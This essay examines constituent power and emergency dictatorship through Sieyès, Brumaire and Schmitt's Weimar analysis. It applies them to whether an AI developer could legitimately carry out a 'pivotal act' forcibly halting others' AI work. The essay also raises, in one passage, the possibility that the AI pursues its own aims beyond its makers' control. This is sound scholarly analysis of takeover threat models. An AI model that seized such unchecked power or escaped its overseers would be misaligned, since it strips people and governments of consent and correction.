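Electing extraordinary representatives requires a rule about who may vote. If an assembly makes that rule, it is choosing the people who are supposed to have authorised it. A contributor to Verfassungsblog notes that the French constitutions of 1791 and 1793 settled who could vote and how foreigners could become citizens. The voter therefore looks more like an office the constitution created than the original source of its authority. If natural law had fixed who belonged to the French nation, as Sieyès supposed, it would be odd that a constitution could add members so easily.

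Pointing to the 40,000 parishes does not solve the problem. They belonged to France because earlier kings had conquered, inherited or bargained for them. Sieyès also wanted to give the vote only to those he called active citizens, which would have excluded many people in the parishes.

The conservative writer Joseph de Maistre made a different objection, in a passage that Loughlin quotes. He asked over whom the people are sovereign. If they are sovereign over themselves, the people who command cannot be quite the same as the people who obey. Since the people can act only through representatives, Maistre concluded that they are a sovereign who cannot exercise sovereignty.

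Loughlin compares three ways out of the circle. Kelsen presupposes a basic norm and refuses to discuss the circle. Schmitt breaks it by assuming that the people were alike enough to be a people before they founded anything. Loughlin finds this prior likeness mysterious, and it also threatens anyone who is unlike the rest.

In Loughlin's own relational account, a founder's claim to speak for "us" comes true only if people recognise themselves in it. The account borrows from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who distinguishes identity as sameness from identity as selfhood, the ability to start something and recognise it as one's own. A people doesn't need sameness beforehand. On this view, the deputies of 17 June made a bid to speak for a nation rather than reporting the will of an existing one, and enough French people accepted it.

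The bid also never becomes final. Loughlin borrows the philosopher Claude Lefort's idea that democracy leaves an "empty place" where the king used to be. Parties, presidents and courts all claim to speak for the people, but none may occupy that place permanently. Constituent power survives the founding as people's ability to dispute such claims.

This reply describes what happened in France better than the other two do. Its weakness is that people can also come to accept a conquest as their own, as the ancestors of many contented citizens did. Recognition proves little unless people could also have withheld it. The idea of the empty place supplies a test, which is whether people who say "not in our name" can keep saying it and act on it. In June 1789, ninety deputies voted against the new title and the argument went on in public, but such opposition would have been much harder by the end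 of 1799.

### Brumaire and the plebiscite

By 1799 Sieyès sat on the Directory, the five-man executive of France's third constitution since the Revolution. He thought the government was hopeless, and amending the constitution would take at least nine years. He was also less attached to legality than his theory suggests. When the Directory used the army against a royalist majority in parliament in 1797, he defended the action and proposed deporting enemies of the state. He now needed a general of his own, and he chose Napoleon Bonaparte, who seemed the most civilian of the generals.

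On 18 Brumaire (9 November) the conspirators told the upper chamber, without producing evidence, that Jacobins, the radical party of the Terror, were plotting against the Republic. The constitution let the upper chamber move parliament out of Paris in an emergency. The chamber did so and also gave Bonaparte command of the local troops. The next day the lower chamber resisted, and soldiers cleared the hall. That evening a remnant of the deputies handed power to three provisional consuls: Bonaparte, Sieyès and Roger Ducos. The coup, which had begun with a lawful vote to protect the constitution, ended that constitution within two days. A deputy who believed the story about the plot might have thought he was voting for a short suspension.

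Sieyès then supplied a draft of the new constitution, which dropped the mandate he had once demanded. Citizens would only help to draw up lists of candidates, and a college that chose its own members would pick the parliament from those lists. Bonaparte, who had the army, rewrote the draft to suit his ambitions, became First Consul, and eased Sieyès out of politics with large estates. Lembcke and Weber say that Sieyès had underestimated Bonaparte's will to power.

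The new government held a plebiscite on the constitution but brought it into force in late December 1799, before anyone knew the result. Voters had to write their choice in open registers. In February 1800 the government announced the count, which *chronology 1800* gives as 3,011,007 in favour and 1,562 against. The historian Claude Langlois later found from the records that officials had roughly doubled the "yes" vote from a true figure of about a million and a half.

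Even that is an enormous majority of those who voted, and Bonaparte was probably popular. The forgery mainly inflated the turnout, which made the country look enthusiastic when most people had stayed at home. Bonaparte held more such votes on his way to becoming emperor, in what the historian Martyn Lyons, cited in Lumen Learning's *Napoleon's Constitution*, called "dictatorship by plebiscite".

Colón-Ríos and colleagues help explain what was wrong with the plebiscite of 1800 apart from the fraud. In their account, a referendum can occasionally express the people's constituent power, when voters use it to change the constitution or order a new one. But officials organise referendums, choose the question and often decide who may vote. The plebiscite did concern a new constitution, but the officials who put it to voters held their posts under that constitution, and a "no" would not have restored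 the old one. Courts elsewhere have had to decide whether later consent can ever make up for a seizure of power, but this vote would be a poor example of such consent.

A developer planning a pivotal act could easily repeat parts of this. It too would announce a danger that outsiders could not check, and it could legitimately keep the evidence secret because publishing it might help rivals. The danger from AI may be real, whereas the Jacobin plot was a pretext, but the deputies of 1799 had no way to tell a real plot from a pretext in the time they had. The developer could answer a comparison with Bonaparte much better if outsiders could examine the evidence well before the emergency.

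A developer might also repeat Sieyès's mistake. The people who carefully plan how to use a powerful AI, and set a date for giving the power back, may not control the AI when the time comes. If the AI pursues its own aims, perhaps nobody at the company will control it.

### Humanity as a constituent subject

Sieyès gives little support to a company that claims to act for humanity. He pictured the world's nations as individuals living outside society, so humanity is still in the position the French were in before they united. On his account, people would at least have to wish to unite before humanity could hold constituent power, and few have expressed that wish.

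Sieyès's pamphlet contains a more promising argument. He distinguishes the interest all citizens share, the interest a person shares with only a few others, and purely personal interest, and he wants a national assembly to act only on the first. Few interests fit that description better than not being killed by an AI. Humanity might therefore count as one people for this purpose, even if it does not for taxes or schools.

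But a shared interest does not by itself create a common will, which Sieyès builds from individual wills and measures by majority. People who all want to survive can still disagree about how dangerous AI is, how much freedom or medical progress to give up for safety, and whom to trust with the job. If a shared interest were enough, anyone who judged it correctly could act without a vote, and Sieyès would have had no reason to count the nobles.

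Theorists have looked for constituent power above the level of the state, mostly in the European Union. Peter Niesen examines the idea of a *mixed* constituent power, in which the same people act as citizens of both their own country and the union. Markus Patberg objects that national governments, which are constituted powers, keep rewriting the union's treaties when a constituent power should do so. In the exchange by Colón-Ríos and colleagues, Hausteiner thinks that a founding in a federal state, whose people exist in several layers, has to pass through all of them and is therefore more demanding than a founding by a single people.

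This is probably the best model available for humanity, because it lets people act together while remaining Kenyans or Koreans. A worldwide rule about AI would need support from people as members of their states and also, somehow, as human beings. The European case is much easier because the union already has an elected parliament, a court and a common citizenship, yet theorists still argue about whether its people have ever exercised constituent power. Even a treaty among all the world's governments would fall short of Patberg's standard, though it would be far closer to a mandate than anything a company could obtain alone.

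In the same exchange, Lokdam describes a problem that a real mandate would itself create. If the European Central Bank has its mandate directly from the people, the mandate has to be rigid, because the bank has no right to adjust it. That rigidity can hinder quick action in an emergency such as the debt crisis of 2011. The mandate may then lapse in practice, leaving unelected experts to act without constraint. An authority over AI would face this problem more often than a central bank does, because the technology it had to control would keep changing.

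Who counts as "the people" could also change. *Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether humans and artificial persons, if any ever exist, would share one constitutional order or live as two groups under something like international law. Whoever founds an order in humanity's name will probably answer that question before most people have thought about it.

### A laboratory without electors

A laboratory might still claim to be an extraordinary representative. Its staff would lack only an election. They could point out that Sieyès freed such representatives from every procedure, that their own role would have one purpose and a limited time, and that humanity could not meet before the danger arrived.

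For Sieyès, however, extraordinary representatives can ignore the old rules because the nation elected them to take its place. He adds that the nation could hardly be unaware of having done so. Nearly everyone on Earth would be unaware of having given the laboratory such a mandate. Sieyès also thought the interest that binds a person to only a few others was the most dangerous kind, because it leads to conspiracy, and he wanted to ban guilds and keep officials out of the legislature. He would probably have objected on the same grounds to a company with shareholders and a lead in a race.

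Recent legal writing about AI supports a similar conclusion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept the law as theirs because institutions that represent them make it and can revise it. It therefore proposes that the public, rather than the company, should adopt the rules that bind an AI model, through recognised procedures. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) starts from Reformation political thought and also concludes that authority over AI must come from the people subject to it. Both works are about regulating AI, not pivotal acts. But if a company should not write the rules for its own model by itself, it has even less claim to write a rule for everyone else's computers.

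Sieyès would still allow a laboratory to publish its evidence and urge governments and voters to decide, because he thinks anyone may call the nation together. Barten's friendly superintelligence, which would warn the public and then switch itself off, would do roughly this. A brief, forced halt to AI development might, at a stretch, resemble the king sweeping aside corporate interests so that the nation could meet, but not if the laboratory kept control of the halt. Sieyès's king was to have no say over the constitution, whereas a laboratory that could restart or destroy everyone's chips would have great influence over how people voted.

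Someone may eventually suggest using AI to stand in for the missing electors. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, October 2026) reports on 40 simulated assemblies that drafted constitutions for a community of AI agents. In each session, one language model played all the characters, including an idealist, a libertarian and, in half the sessions, an authoritarian "Hegemon". The assemblies' 627 clauses were legally competent and sometimes inventive. Ricaud and Galushko nevertheless call the exercise only a "synthetic approximation of constituent power", because the models lack sovereign political agency and a democratic mandate.

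Their results give further reasons for caution. In two of the six model families, the Hegemon voted for every clause, although its role was to oppose the others. Provisions about humans appeared in only 13 of the 40 sessions, largely because the instructions did not include a request for them. Better instructions could fix that omission, but whoever wrote them would then be deciding much of what the assembly appeared to decide for itself.

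## The Weimar Republic: suspending a constitution or replacing it

In 1799 a French deputy could vote one day to protect the constitution and find the next day that he had helped to end it. Carl Schmitt built a theory on the difference between suspending a constitution and replacing it. He published it in 1921, early in the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, and by 1933 the republic's history included examples of both.

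Schmitt's main word, "dictatorship", can mislead modern readers. Anna-Bettina Kaiser's essay in *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) points out that Germans of the time often used the word innocently, as another name for emergency rule under a constitution.

### The Roman dictator

Schmitt took his model from the Roman Republic. When an enemy approached or a revolt broke out, the Senate could ask a consul, one of the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator. The dictator was appointed for a particular task, such as winning a war, and held office for six months at most. He could override other officials and ignore many of the protections citizens normally had against magistrates. But he was meant to defend the constitution and had no authority to replace it. According to legend, Cincinnatus left his plough to become dictator, beat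 the enemy and gave up the office after sixteen days.

In *Dictatorship* (1921, English translation 2014), Schmitt calls this kind of dictatorship commissarial because the dictator acts under a commission from someone else. A commissarial dictator breaks the law to rescue the system that appointed him, whereas a sovereign dictator uses the crisis to replace that system.

Rome eventually had something like the second kind too. In 82 BC the general Sulla won a civil war and had himself made dictator, with no time limit, to write laws and reorganise the republic. He later resigned, but the constitution he left behind was largely his own work. A dictator can therefore replace the old order even if he later gives up power voluntarily.

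According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt found the modern turning point in the French Revolution. Kings had long sent out commissars with dictatorial powers, but the commissars remained the king's agents, and the king decided when there was an emergency. The revolutionary governments decided that for themselves. They claimed to act for the French people, whom they were ruling by force, and did not claim to be sovereign themselves.

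A sovereign dictator also has a commission, at least in theory. It comes from the people, whom he also commands, and lasts until a new constitution is in force. Schmitt thought a dictatorship that did not aim to make itself unnecessary was plain despotism. Both kinds of dictator may therefore sincerely promise to leave when the work is done.

### The National Assembly of 1919

Schmitt's German example of a sovereign dictatorship was the National Assembly, which German men and women elected in January 1919 to write a constitution after the monarchy had collapsed the previous November. The Assembly met on 6 February, and the constitution came into effect in August. In those six months, no higher law limited what the Assembly could do, because the old constitution was gone and the new one was not finished. In a 1926 article, Schmitt defined sovereign dictatorship by this situation, writing that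 a national assembly exercises it when a revolution has abolished one constitution and the next is not yet in force.

The Assembly did well on most of the points that worry people about dictators. Voters had chosen it for this task, which it completed quickly. Sieyès would have disliked that it then stayed on as the ordinary parliament, but it left office in June 1920.

The founding was still violent. Radical socialists wanted a republic of workers' councils instead, and in April 1919 they proclaimed one in Munich. Schmitt's English translators recount that the Free Corps, volunteer units that fought for the government, helped retake the city in early May and summarily executed hundreds of communists. Schmitt was working in the army's administration in Munich at the time, so when he wrote that an assembly could hold power without legal limits, he had seen the violence this could involve.

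### Emergency rule under Article 48

The new constitution included a commissarial dictatorship of its own. Article 48 let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public security and order, and suspend seven listed basic rights, among them personal liberty, free speech and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, which could cancel his measures.

The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, had used the article more than a hundred times by 1923. Kaiser thinks the republic might have collapsed in those years without it. The ordinary constitution survived each time, so Ebert's use of the article was close to the Roman model. One difference is that Ebert both decided that there was an emergency and dealt with it, while in Rome the Senate and a consul made that decision and somebody else dealt with the emergency.

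Schmitt saw the danger early and in 1921 asked lawyers to read Article 48 narrowly. But in 1924 he argued for a wide reading in a speech to Germany's constitutional lawyers at Jena. Most of his colleagues thought the president could set aside only the seven listed rights, while Schmitt thought the president's measures could also breach other parts of the constitution. He still regarded this power as commissarial, because a minimum of the constitution's institutions had to survive. He also warned that the power was open to abuse because the Reichstag had never passed the statute that was supposed to fix the details of Article 48.

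Article 48 let the Reichstag cancel the president's emergency measures, but this safeguard failed because Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled an emergency financial decree. President Paul von Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the measures. After that, chancellors governed largely by presidential decree, although the text of Article 48 had not changed.

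Two years later Chancellor Franz von Papen used the article against Prussia, by far the largest German state. On 20 July 1932 he removed its government under an emergency decree and took charge himself as Reich commissioner. The disorder was real, and street fighting had killed people. But Prussia was also the last stronghold of the parties that had founded the republic, as Dominik Rennert notes in his essay for Kumm and colleagues. Schmitt was Papen's legal adviser. In October a constitutional court ruled that Papen could temporarily exercise the Prussian ministers' powers but that they were still the lawful ministers. They kept their titles but never regained their powers.

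### The Enabling Act

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. When fire gutted the Reichstag building four weeks later, Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend the seven rights "until further notice", and they stayed suspended as long as the regime lasted. Kaiser thinks this made Hitler a sovereign dictator even before the law usually regarded as the end of the republic.

That law was the Enabling Act of 23 March. Its five short articles look almost moderate in *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, the translation from German History in Documents and Images. The cabinet could make laws on its own, and these could depart from the constitution as long as they did not affect the institution of the Reichstag or of the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states. The president's powers stayed as they were. The Act would lapse on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another cabinet took office.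 Hitler told the deputies that he would use it only in emergencies.

The Enabling Act altered the constitution, so it needed a two-thirds majority. German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted* explains that the governing parties were still 31 votes short after illegally excluding the Communist deputies. They won over the Catholic Centre Party with a promise to respect the Church. According to Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act*, members of the SA and SS, the armed branches of the Nazi party, surrounded the building during the vote. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* adds that German judges did not challenge the law and continued to treat Hitler's government as legitimate.

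The limits written into the Act did not last. By July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party. The government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934, and when Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the president's powers. In 1937 a Reichstag made up of Nazis and their guests renewed the Act. The regime never formally repealed the Weimar constitution. Caldwell (1997), in *Popular Sovereignty and the Crisis of German Constitutional Law*, says that the Act gave Nazi rule a "gloss of constitutionality", making it appear that the democracy had legally surrendered to its most extreme enemy.

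### Four tests

These cases suggest four tests for telling a suspension from a replacement.

| | Who gave the commission | Fixed end | Power of recall | Return of the old order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictator | A consul, at the Senate's request | Six months at most | Little, but the term was short | Yes |
| National Assembly, 1919 | The voters | When it finished the constitution | None in law | No |
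| Article 48 under Ebert | The constitution | When order returned | The Reichstag | Yes |
| Prussia, 1932 | The president | None | The president | Allowed in law, but never happened |
| Enabling Act, 1933 | The Reichstag, under threat | 1 April 1937 | The Reichstag and president, on paper | Allowed on paper, but never happened |

Strictly speaking, Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship differ only in whether the old order returns. The other tests help show whether anyone can hold the actor to a promise to restore it.

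A fixed end date is weak evidence that a dictatorship is commissarial. The Enabling Act had an exact expiry date, and judged by its text alone it would count as a commissarial dictatorship with unusually clear terms. Ebert's emergencies had no such date, yet they ended. A date matters only if someone other than the actor can enforce it, so the power of recall is more important, and in Germany that power was gone by 1930. The survival of the old institutions is not enough either, since the Reichstag continued to meet until 1942, mostly to applaud Hitler's speeches.

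### From the emergency to the founding

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt stopped treating emergency power as something a constitution grants. Kaiser traces the book's first chapter to a quarrel in Prussia between 1859 and 1866. The king wanted money for a larger army, and the lower house of parliament refused it. The constitution required them to agree on a budget but had no rule for what would happen if they failed to. The leading commentary on the case concluded that "constitutional law stops here". Schmitt thought constitutional law became interesting at this point, because somebody was going to decide, and whoever did was the sovereign. He argued that legal rules work only in normal conditions, so somebody has to judge whether conditions are normal and, if they are not, make them so.

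*Constitutional Theory* (1928) turned this figure into the founder of an order. Schmitt held that the sovereign in a modern state had to be the people, and he defined constituent power as a political will that decides the type and form of a people's existence. He called that basic decision the constitution. The clauses of the constitutional document are only constitutional laws, which owe their validity to the decision.

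Vlad Perju, in his essay for Kumm and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two clauses of the Weimar constitution. Article 1 made Germany a republic whose power came from the people, while Article 112 protected Germans from extradition. Under the text, the Reichstag could amend either by the same procedure. Schmitt replied that this was true only of the rule on extradition. He argued that no two-thirds majority could turn Germany into an absolute monarchy or a soviet republic, because only the people could replace their decision about what kind of state they lived in.

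The sovereign who decides on the exception can also be a founder. At its most extreme, that decision sets aside the whole legal order, and someone then has to establish what will count as normal. A sovereign dictator does both in the people's name. He has no written authority, because the old constitution is gone and the new one does not yet provide a procedure for granting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schmitt answers that a people exists before any procedure does, as long as its members share an identity they would fight and die for against an enemy.

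For Schmitt, citizens who do not share the identity become enemies within, and he wrote in 1926 that democracy requires, if need be, the "elimination or eradication of heterogeneity". Perju argues that this is circular. The people's unity is supposed to come first and justify the constitution, but if a dictator has to produce that unity by driving people out, it results from his power and cannot also be the source of his authority.

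### Success and authority

It is hard to distinguish authority from success in Schmitt's theory. His sovereign is whoever can suspend the law and restore order, whether or not any law recognises that person. Kaiser remarks that one could read Schmitt's famous definition as an elegant way of saying that whoever has the power is sovereign. On that reading, a developer that destroyed the world's AI chips would be sovereign just because it survived.

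Lars Vinx, whom Ewa Atanassow cites in her essay for Kumm and colleagues, reads Schmitt more generously. On his reading, the sovereign's decision has to express an identity that many people already share, and it becomes legitimate only if enough of them embrace it. This excludes a usurper whom nobody supports. But the sovereign may suppress the people who disagree, and Schmitt wanted the rest to vote only on questions that their leader put to them. Bonaparte's plebiscite of 1800 comes close to what Schmitt recommended.

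Schmitt's career makes the objection much stronger. Before 1933 he used his theory of amendment to oppose a Nazi takeover by legal means. Afterwards he joined the regime and adapted the argument. He reasoned that since no amendment can end a constitution, the events of 1933 must have been a true revolution, in which the German people had exercised its constituent power. He devoted himself to removing Jewish influence from German legal scholarship. After Hitler ordered the killing of rivals in his own party in 1934, Schmitt defended him in the essay "The Führer Protects the Law".

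Scholars disagree about why Schmitt did this. Some blame ambition and opportunism, while others see it as continuous with his earlier attacks on liberalism. Kaiser gives the first view some support by showing that Schmitt took a different position on emergencies in each phase of his life. Whatever Schmitt's motives were, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his theory seems to make Hitler's rule perfectly legitimate. This comes close to refuting the theory, since a theory of legitimate founding should exclude Hitler's regime if it excludes anything. But people can still use the distinction between the two kinds of dictatorship without accepting what Schmitt believed about peoples and their enemies.

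### Can law govern an emergency?

Liberals reply that Schmitt made emergencies lawless by definition. In the 1920s "state of exception" was a technical term, derived from the French "state of siege", for a condition in which the government could suspend certain rights while the rest of the law stayed in force. Kaiser compares this condition to the Covid restrictions. Schmitt redefined it as a total catastrophe, like the aftermath of a nuclear attack, in which no law could operate. She objects that he and his later readers then applied conclusions about the catastrophe to ordinary constitutional law.

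The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many Western democracies seem to have nobody who could suspend the entire law, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no legal order. Schmitt's best answer is that nobody can foresee every emergency, so the law can only name who decides. But naming that person already limits the power substantially, particularly if somebody else must carry out the decision and a third body can end it. The Romans managed with roughly this kind of rule for about three centuries.

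Atanassow points to a liberal tradition of emergency power that runs from John Locke through the American framers to Abraham Lincoln. In 1861 Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, while Congress was not sitting. He defended his decision to Congress when it met, and Congress later gave him statutory authority. In 1864, during the Civil War, he held an election that he expected to lose. Some of what he did was probably illegal, but he left voters able to remove him.

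Weimar is an awkward example for both sides. Its emergency law failed, but largely because the president could dismiss the body that was supposed to check him, a flaw that constitutional drafters can correct. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 weakened the president, as Caldwell notes, and also put certain basic principles beyond the reach of any amendment, an idea Schmitt had helped to make respectable.

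### A pivotal act by these tests

The four tests come from the history of states and have to be stretched somewhat to apply to an AI developer, but the results are still fairly clear.

No existing body could commission a pivotal act on behalf of everyone the act would affect. A company's board cannot authorise its staff to do what the company has no right to do. If a government ordered the act, its own citizens could regard the developer as a kind of commissar, but people in Brazil or India whose computers stopped working would not have commissioned anyone.

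The act would presumably last until people knew how to build AI safely. This is a task, like a Roman dictator's, and is not sinister. But its completion would be harder to judge, because any Roman could see whether the enemy had left, while whether a superintelligence is safe is a difficult technical question. The developer would probably know the most about the answer and also have the most to lose if it were yes, since the act would then end.

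By design, nobody could remove the developer from power, because an act that governments could call off would not count as pivotal. The developer would have planned in advance to escape the control of every parliament, whereas Hindenburg needed a loophole to escape his own.

A commissarial dictator restores normal conditions, but a pivotal act would not, because those conditions are the danger it is meant to end. Before the act, anyone with enough money and chips could try to build a superintelligence. Even if people eventually resumed that work, they would need somebody's permission. By Schmitt's definition this looks like a sovereign dictatorship, though its claim to legitimacy would be much weaker than that of the National Assembly of 1919, which was elected.

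The strongest argument that a pivotal act would not replace the constitution is that everything except AI development might go on under the old law. Parliaments would sit, courts would enforce contracts, and voters could still remove their governments. Ebert suspended personal liberty and free speech, and the republic survived. Losing the freedom to train very large AI models seems a much smaller loss to most people, since they would never have used it.

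Schmitt's own theory supports this argument. A country that can no longer build advanced AI is still a republic or a monarchy, and its people's decision about their form of government still stands. The freedom to build AI looks more like the Weimar rule on extradition than like the article that made Germany a republic. Most states have also renounced biological weapons by treaty, and nobody thinks that this made them different states.

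This argument is stronger on how much law would change at first than on who could change more of it later. The states that renounced biological weapons did so by agreement and can withdraw. The Enabling Act also listed institutions that the cabinet would leave alone, but the cabinet abolished one of them within a year because nobody could enforce the list. A developer might sincerely promise to touch nothing but AI. But to enforce the ban, it would have to watch chip factories, power supplies and research laboratories, and it would decide for itself what counted as AI development.

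Schmitt would have gone further. He thought that a people who let an outsider make the final decision about war no longer existed as an independent political community. By that standard, a developer able to defeat every army would end the independence of every state at once, even if it never interfered with their courts. This seems too strong, since Japan has renounced war in its constitution since 1947 and relies on American protection, yet is plainly still a political community. But the Japanese can amend their constitution and end the alliance. States under a pivotal act would be in a comparable position only if they could switch off the enforcement themselves, and if the developer gave them that power, the governments the act was meant to withstand could reverse it.

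## Soares's proposal to end the danger and hand over the future

By Schmitt's definition, a developer that forcibly stopped everyone else's AI projects would look like a sovereign dictator. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued in 2022 that it need not become one. Critics kept asking him whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over everyone's fate. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022), he replied that it should not, but that a few people might still have to carry out a pivotal act.

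### A rescue without a programme

Soares would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of powerful AI. Since none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe, and he expects a committee would do it badly. But he calls it morally imperative that a small group not directly decide how the future goes. He therefore thinks the group should end the danger, then hand the larger question of what to do with the future to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth.

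Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place for the next two thousand years. Any society that fixed its values today would make the same mistake, so the restriction applies to governments and nations as much as to companies. It even applies to humanity as a whole, and he rejects settling everything at once by a binding worldwide vote.

Soares calls the situation an enormous moral hazard, meaning that people with the power to save the world will be tempted to remake it as they like. He thinks they should plan for this temptation in advance, since doing nothing would let the world end. Under his proposal, they would keep the world out of danger while others chose its future.

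One critic replied that no neutral process exists, because people can let values develop in many ways, most of them bad, and whoever picks one will pick it by their own values. Rob Bensinger, a colleague who had helped edit the essay, answered that Soares meant a future that does not favour the values of whoever operates the AI, not one with no basis in human values. This is a fair reading of the essay, but it does not answer the critic's objection, because the operators would still have to choose the process.

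Another reader asked why a small group should not decide, if it decided well, and said that humanity's wisest achievements, such as ending smallpox, did not seem to be worldwide collaborations. Smallpox is a poor example, because the World Health Organization ran the campaign and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it.

### Would they really hand it over?

Soares was fairly optimistic that humanity would find a process if it survived long enough to look. With no risk of anyone destroying the world tomorrow, people could take their time, and science has a good record on problems that seemed hard. Alignment researchers had already made some progress on how to pass the decision on.

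Soares was also optimistic about the people who would hand over the future. He argued that anyone who made a powerful AI safe and ended the danger would have to be unusually competent and sane, and he expected such people to be more willing than most to give up control. They would see that locking in their present morals would be a mistake even by their own standards. As far as he knew, every serious alignment researcher was already trying to avoid leaving fingerprints on the future, which he wrote a cynic would not have predicted.

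A cynic might well have predicted that researchers would promise to give up power, because they lose nothing by promising this while they have none, and the promise makes other people less afraid of them. The argument from competence also assumes that the people who make an AI safe will command it. Sieyès made a similar assumption about the coup he planned, and he was wrong. Soares's evidence is about researchers, but executives, investors or a government might be in command instead.

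### Agreement before the act

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, replied that planning on a pivotal act is dangerous and that nobody yet knows whether worldwide collaboration is feasible. Before anyone used a very powerful AI, he wanted the major states to agree on its purpose and rule out using it until its makers could prove it safe. They could easily agree to use it for medical research, but agreeing to use it to prevent global catastrophes would be harder, because that could involve surveillance and affect nuclear forces. Belfield would do some of the political work before the act, whereas Soares leaves nearly all of it until afterwards.

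Bensinger doubted that there would be time. In Go, AI went from first beating a professional in a standard game to being unbeatable by any human in less than a year. He expected a similarly short interval in science, perhaps one year or perhaps five, and thought most hopes for governance needed about fifty. He also pointed out that no government was a major player in advanced AI research, and he expected that to continue. In late 2026, governments still weren't major players in developing the leading models.

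Belfield thought that large states would gain access to the most dangerous AI first and individuals last. He thought the major states could agree, then stop the technology from spreading, then regulate companies and individuals. He considered fifty years too pessimistic. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed the convention in 1972. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, took about two years.

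These cases show that states can write a treaty in under five years, but New START built on decades of earlier treaties, and the biological weapons convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. If the interval is one to five years, Bensinger seems to be right about timing. But the shortage of time is also a problem for Soares, because if states cannot prepare a treaty in five years, they are unlikely to have prepared a body that could take over from the developer. The developer would then have to design one itself or hold on to power until somebody else did.

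### The long reflection

Soares refers his readers to the *long reflection*, an idea from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction, then work out what kind of future would be best, and only then do anything irreversible. Most people would continue their ordinary lives during the reflection, which Ord thought might be worth spending centuries on.

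Nobody has designed the long reflection in any detail. Ord describes a period and its purpose, but no assembly or voting rule. Everyone could take part by reading and arguing, although someone in North Korea could do so only if North Korea changed first. People could reject a conclusion by continuing to argue against it. But somebody would eventually have to declare that humanity had thought for long enough, and it is unclear who.

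Keeping the peace would also take more than a ban on dangerous AI, because a rich group could pre-empt the discussion by, for instance, settling other star systems under its own rules. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only a strong world government could hold back such changes for so long. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill acknowledges that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in values, a difficulty he calls the lock-in paradox.

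Soares would prefer a short reflection if that is enough. Copies of human minds running on computers, or AIs that people had good reason to trust, could do a great deal of thinking in little time. This would reduce how long someone has to hold emergency power, but also make it harder for everyone else to take part. In a 2026 discussion about how long to pause AI development, one participant objected that even five to ten years, about two elections, would be too short for ordinary people to understand and consent to what came next.

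### Coherent extrapolated volition

The other usual candidate is *coherent extrapolated volition*. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition*, what he would want if he knew the facts, is for box B.

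The AI would work this out for everyone and act where the results agreed. Three things would make it more cautious. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would be unhappy both with a banana and without one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent. The AI would also need more agreement to push humanity into a particular future than to keep it out of a bad one. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worried that building in such rules from the start could make it too hard to adopt better ones.

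He meant this only as a starting point. If humanity's inferred wish were for a legislature or a constitution instead, the AI would replace itself with that, and it would shut down if the wish were to have no such AI.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains how this could follow a pivotal act. Coherent extrapolated volition is much too hard for a first attempt, so a project would use a simpler AI to end the immediate danger. The project's members would agree beforehand to aim for it with a later AI.

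The programmers would design it. Yudkowsky calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more votes than anyone else, but he admits that their starting point would have a large effect. Different starting definitions might lead to much the same result, or to different results that each remained stable. Soares is more confident, and writes that if the people in charge do their job correctly, it should not matter who they are. He guesses that an AI following his own extrapolated wishes would do almost the same as one following everybody's. One reader objected that nobody can know beforehand where reflection will lead, so Soares was probably describing values he already had. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill and colleagues, argues against expecting people's values to converge, and considers trade and compromise between people with different aims instead. If values do not converge,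 the programmers' starting definition could permanently decide the outcome.

The AI would count every living human, including small children and people who have never heard of AI. It would leave out animals and the dead, partly because the humans it counted could decide to include them. Arbital presents the living as an obvious group for everyone to settle on. A commenter disagreed, saying that a rich person might want influence to count and someone with many children might want future generations to count. Counting everyone equally would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The people counted would not take part by voting or making speeches, because the AI would infer each person's answer.

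The rule for combining the answers matters too. One version treats people's wishes like parties bargaining in a parliament, and if the talks fail, a randomly chosen person gets everything. Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in this. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the talks fail, everyone else faces a 1 percent chance of a future worth −100 and a 99 percent chance of one worth at most +1, for an average of at most −0.01. They would do better to accept a future worth 0 to them, so the 1 percent could demand everything. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023 and added that anyone who could not reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to build the system.

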